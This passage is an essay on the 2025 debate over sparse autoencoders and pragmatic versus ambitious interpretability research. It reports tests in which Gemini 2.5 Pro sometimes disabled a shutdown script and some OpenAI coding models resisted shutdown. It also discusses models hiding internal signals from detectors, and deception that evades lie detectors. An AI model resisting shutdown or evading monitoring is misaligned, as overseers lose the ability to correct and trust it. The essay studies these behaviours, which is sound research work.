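Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's 2024 study of SAEs on GPT-4, replied four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, giving his own opinion rather than OpenAI's. He compared the pragmatic approach to debugging a program with print statements. Each one reveals a little, and the programmer may piece together a misleading picture. A proper debugger can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thought a full mechanistic account would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model may or may not be scheming. He also expected people who know why a safety method works to have a better idea of when it will stop working.

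Gao disagreed that ambitious work lacks feedback. To test whether people understand a model's features, researchers could replace its real activations with ones predicted from the written explanations and see how much worse the model performs. To test a circuit, they could disrupt everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation. He conceded that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests anyone has devised, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now. He saw this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve. But somebody still has to decide whether a better score on a weak test means anything, a difficulty the DeepMind team would recognize.

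As evidence of progress, Gao compared circuits from a well-known 2022 study and from recent OpenAI work. The 2022 study explained one simple behaviour of a language model with over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or more than 1,500 channels in total. OpenAI's circuits explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, OpenAI had trained new models from scratch to have simpler circuits, while the 2022 study analysed an existing model. Gao guessed that OpenAI's method could be extended to existing models. He also noted that randomly chosen neurons in the new models were much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

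Gao was defending the goal of fully understanding networks, and his best example did not use SAEs. He also listed Anthropic's circuit tracing as an ambitious approach that gives up some rigour to work on large models. So by December 2025, a researcher could be pessimistic about SAEs and still hope to understand networks completely. Nanda and Lindsey had both commented on drafts of Gao's post.

One commenter doubted that the goal was attainable even in principle, because a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Even answering a single question about the model would require showing that nothing elsewhere in it invalidated the answer. If Gao would settle for answers that were only more reliable than those from other methods, the commenter saw no reason to call the programme ambitious instead of pragmatic. Another commenter made a better argument for Gao's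 side. If developers use a simple internal signal to detect bad behaviour and then train or select models against it, they encourage models that hide the signal. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and would give developers a better chance of fixing the cause.

David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability laboratory, objected on different grounds in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He gave it as a workshop talk before posting it on 9 December. He compared pragmatic interpretability to making spectacles in Venice around 1600, which was very useful. But Galileo discovered Jupiter's moons by pointing a telescope at the sky when, Bau said, there was no practical reason to do so. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to study what thinking is, because it gives people a second example of intelligence that they can take apart.

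A reader pointed out that Galileo hoped to settle a great scientific question of his time and was not idly curious. Bau agreed and changed the text. The change brings him closer to the DeepMind team, which also allows for curiosity. They still disagree about whether researchers should drop an interesting finding they can't connect to a task.

A commenter under the DeepMind essay argued against requiring research plans to pay off within ten years. The commenter said that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that such a requirement might exclude work like theirs. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes in small steps. The thread soon turned into an argument about how to do AI safety research in general, and hardly anyone defended sparse autoencoders.

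A commenter objected that some simple methods may work only because current models do not resist them. One example is beginning a model's answer for it, which had worked better than SAEs at extracting secrets in experiments by Cywiński and colleagues. If more capable models learn to resist this, SAEs might do better by comparison, though they would still have to find the secret.

### Did public argument change anyone's mind?

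Potts thinks evidence influenced the change less than it should have. Negative evaluations of SAEs had little effect, he says, until influential people who had worked on SAEs began to voice doubts. Opinion then changed with what he calls shocking abruptness. He compares the reaction to concluding that carpentry is useless when the evidence showed only that jigsaws are for cutting curves.

Smith, a researcher at DeepMind, says in his review that he wrote his 2024 essay politely because he expected most readers to lean towards the view he was attacking. He says he also hedged to avoid publishing a post called "here's why SAEs are doomed". In a comment under the December essay, a co-author of a 2021 list of open problems in AI safety wrote that he had left interpretability off the list because he doubted it would work. He blamed the field's long commitment to it on a culture of "genius worship"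 around Olah, though many readers disagreed with him.

But the DeepMind researchers had named AxBench, an evaluation by Potts and his colleagues, among their reasons in March 2025, two months after it appeared. It had therefore influenced the people whose opinion he says mattered. Insiders and critics are also hard to separate. They differed largely in who changed their minds first, and two of the DeepMind researchers had worked on the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

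The DeepMind team wrote in its December essay that it would have struggled to reach its conclusion with any confidence if it had not tested SAEs on tasks. This agrees with what Nanda had said on X in March, though he admitted that the probing experiment was "more emotionally salient" than his other reasons. People don't always know what persuaded them, and a failed experiment is a more respectable reason to give than a discouraging conversation. Still, the team gave much the same account in March and in December, and the experiments were real, so the account is probably mostly right.

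Smith believes his essay anticipated the change but "probably mostly" didn't cause it. He may have had more influence as first author of the March post.

The public exchanges changed Nanda's ideas about what to test and Marks's understanding of what other people had hoped for from SAEs, but neither man changed his assessment of SAEs because of them. In March 2025 Nanda told Marks that he was excited about tasks that involve debugging or understanding a model, partly because of Marks's auditing game, and asked for more suggestions. The December essay uses that game as an example and mentions Marks's similar ideas about testing methods on practical problems. Marks wrote that a reply under the post had made clear to him how many people had valued SAEs as a step towards a complete inventory of a model's concepts.

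LessWrong's curators, who promote selected posts to a wider readership, picked the March post partly because it seemed "pretty well-calibrated about the extent of the update". They were rewarding a public change of mind, at least one that was carefully explained, but their choice doesn't show how many readers changed their own minds. It is also compatible with Potts's complaint, since a measured post can provoke an exaggerated reaction. Promoting the post also made it harder to separate the effect of the results from that of the publicity.

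Paper counts are only weak evidence of how researchers' expectations changed. Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies in 2026, so research on SAEs continued, but a total doesn't show whether the rate was rising or falling. Even if a monthly count showed a drop after March 2025, some researchers may have moved to transcoders because Anthropic's new attribution graphs looked promising, rather than because SAEs had disappointed them. Models were also changing quickly, which the DeepMind team gives as a separate reason for its new approach.

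Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) appeared in the same month as the DeepMind essay and treats the approach as a research agenda of its own. It lists both Nanda and Marks under that agenda, along with the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Such a broad list gives little indication of how many people had changed what they do. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six orientations in the field, so the pragmatic approach had not simply replaced the ambitious one.

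The most likely account, given the order of events and the reasons people gave, is that experiments changed the minds of the DeepMind team, and the team's standing then led other people to take those results more seriously than earlier criticism. Nobody can say how quickly opinion would have moved without the post, but AxBench and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues would still have given researchers reasons to doubt.

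### Readings that went too far

Some people drew conclusions from the DeepMind post that were not in it. One person submitted a post to LessWrong arguing that the sparse features SAEs look for do not exist in language models. The writer reasoned that because every dimension of a model's final activation affects the score of every possible next token, the representation must be dense, and any sparse description of it must be an artifact of training. The writer cited the DeepMind post as a sign that researchers had become sceptical, and concluded that a method with false assumptions was bound to perform poorly.

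The mathematical argument fails because a vector with no zeros can still be the sum of only two latents' directions. Whether real activations have this structure is an empirical question. The DeepMind post doesn't support the conclusion either, since the DeepMind team thought that SAEs found far more structure than chance would produce.

LessWrong's automatic screening rejected the submission, so it can't have misled many people. Potts says people he knows made a milder version of the same mistake, becoming more sceptical of interpretability as a whole after DeepMind's posts. He thinks the team gave the ambitious goal only about four years, when it might need 40 or 400. Potts had already called it "an awkward time" for the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025). He wrote that the field's methods were improving quickly, but that outsiders responded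 with anything from scepticism to dismissal.

People had also exaggerated in the opposite direction, by overstating the field's progress. In 2024 Casper drew attention to a policy memo in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that recent advances had "resolved" the problem that nobody can see how AI models reach their conclusions. Casper thought Anthropic's publicity was partly responsible. Commenters answered that Anthropic had been clear about how much remained to be done, and that Andreessen Horowitz was to blame for its own false statement. Casper accepted most of this but still thought that a claim such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" would encourage the misunderstanding.

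### What the laboratories use now

DeepMind continued to supply SAEs to other researchers. On 22 December 2025, three weeks after its essay, it announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the public collection that AxBench had tested. In the essay, the team still calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. Researchers it supervised were using SAEs to study why models invent facts when they came across latents that seemed to track whether a model could recall facts about a person or thing. Turning these latents up or down could make the model invent an answer or decline to answer for lack of information. The team recommends this approach of using an SAE to find a hypothesis and a separate experiment to test it.

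Public collections matter for this use because they spare researchers the large amount of compute needed to train SAEs. Potts estimates that retraining the original Gemma Scope would cost between $210,000 and $350,000 in computing time, not counting the cost of running the language models and storing their activations. Smith leaves open whether SAEs have been worth developing.

For its own investigations, the DeepMind team often uses something simpler. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal and learned that the machine would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt to preserve itself. The researchers read the reasoning it had written and found that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, it always complied.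 They never needed to look at its activations. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not cover every model.)

Anthropic has continued to develop methods that read activations, and in 2026 it introduced natural language autoencoders, which replace the latents of an SAE with ordinary English. One copy of the language model receives an activation and writes a short description of it, and another copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close match. According to Šekrst and Geld, the versions for three Claude models explain about 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%, so the new method doesn't seem to have solved the problem of missing information, though the figures come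 from different models and layers.

Anthropic used the method to investigate Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes treated an English-speaking user as if they were Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. The descriptions pointed the researchers towards faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. In another case, the model ignored a tool's result and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions suggested it was relying on a stored answer, and attribution graphs confirmed this. So in 2026 Anthropic was still using transcoders to check the results of a newer method.

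The researchers checked what they found with the tool against independent evidence, such as the training data, as in the best uses of SAEs. Anthropic says it reads the descriptions for general themes and doesn't rely on single claims. It needs this caution because the training objective rewards a description for identifying an activation, not for explaining it correctly. Šekrst and Geld give the example of descriptions saying that a model believes it is being tested. Anthropic showed that the underlying state changes as expected when researchers make a prompt more realistic or steer the model. But a state that recorded only how artificial the prompt looked would change in the same way, so the experiments don't show that the model has the belief.

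Standards of evidence have changed more clearly than the choice of tools. In 2024 Casper complained that Anthropic had not compared its SAEs with any serious competitor. By 2026 researchers were testing SAEs against random directions, prompting, fine-tuning and language models that read the text, and some who favoured SAEs reported the comparisons in which they did worse. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms, and cite several recent papers which argue that such claims should be falsifiable and reproducible. They also list the reliability of proxies among the field's open problems. The DeepMind team acknowledges that this problem applies to its approach too. For example, a lie detector that catches only models which write "I should lie now" would do well on a test made of such cases, but would miss any model that deceived people without stating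 its intention.
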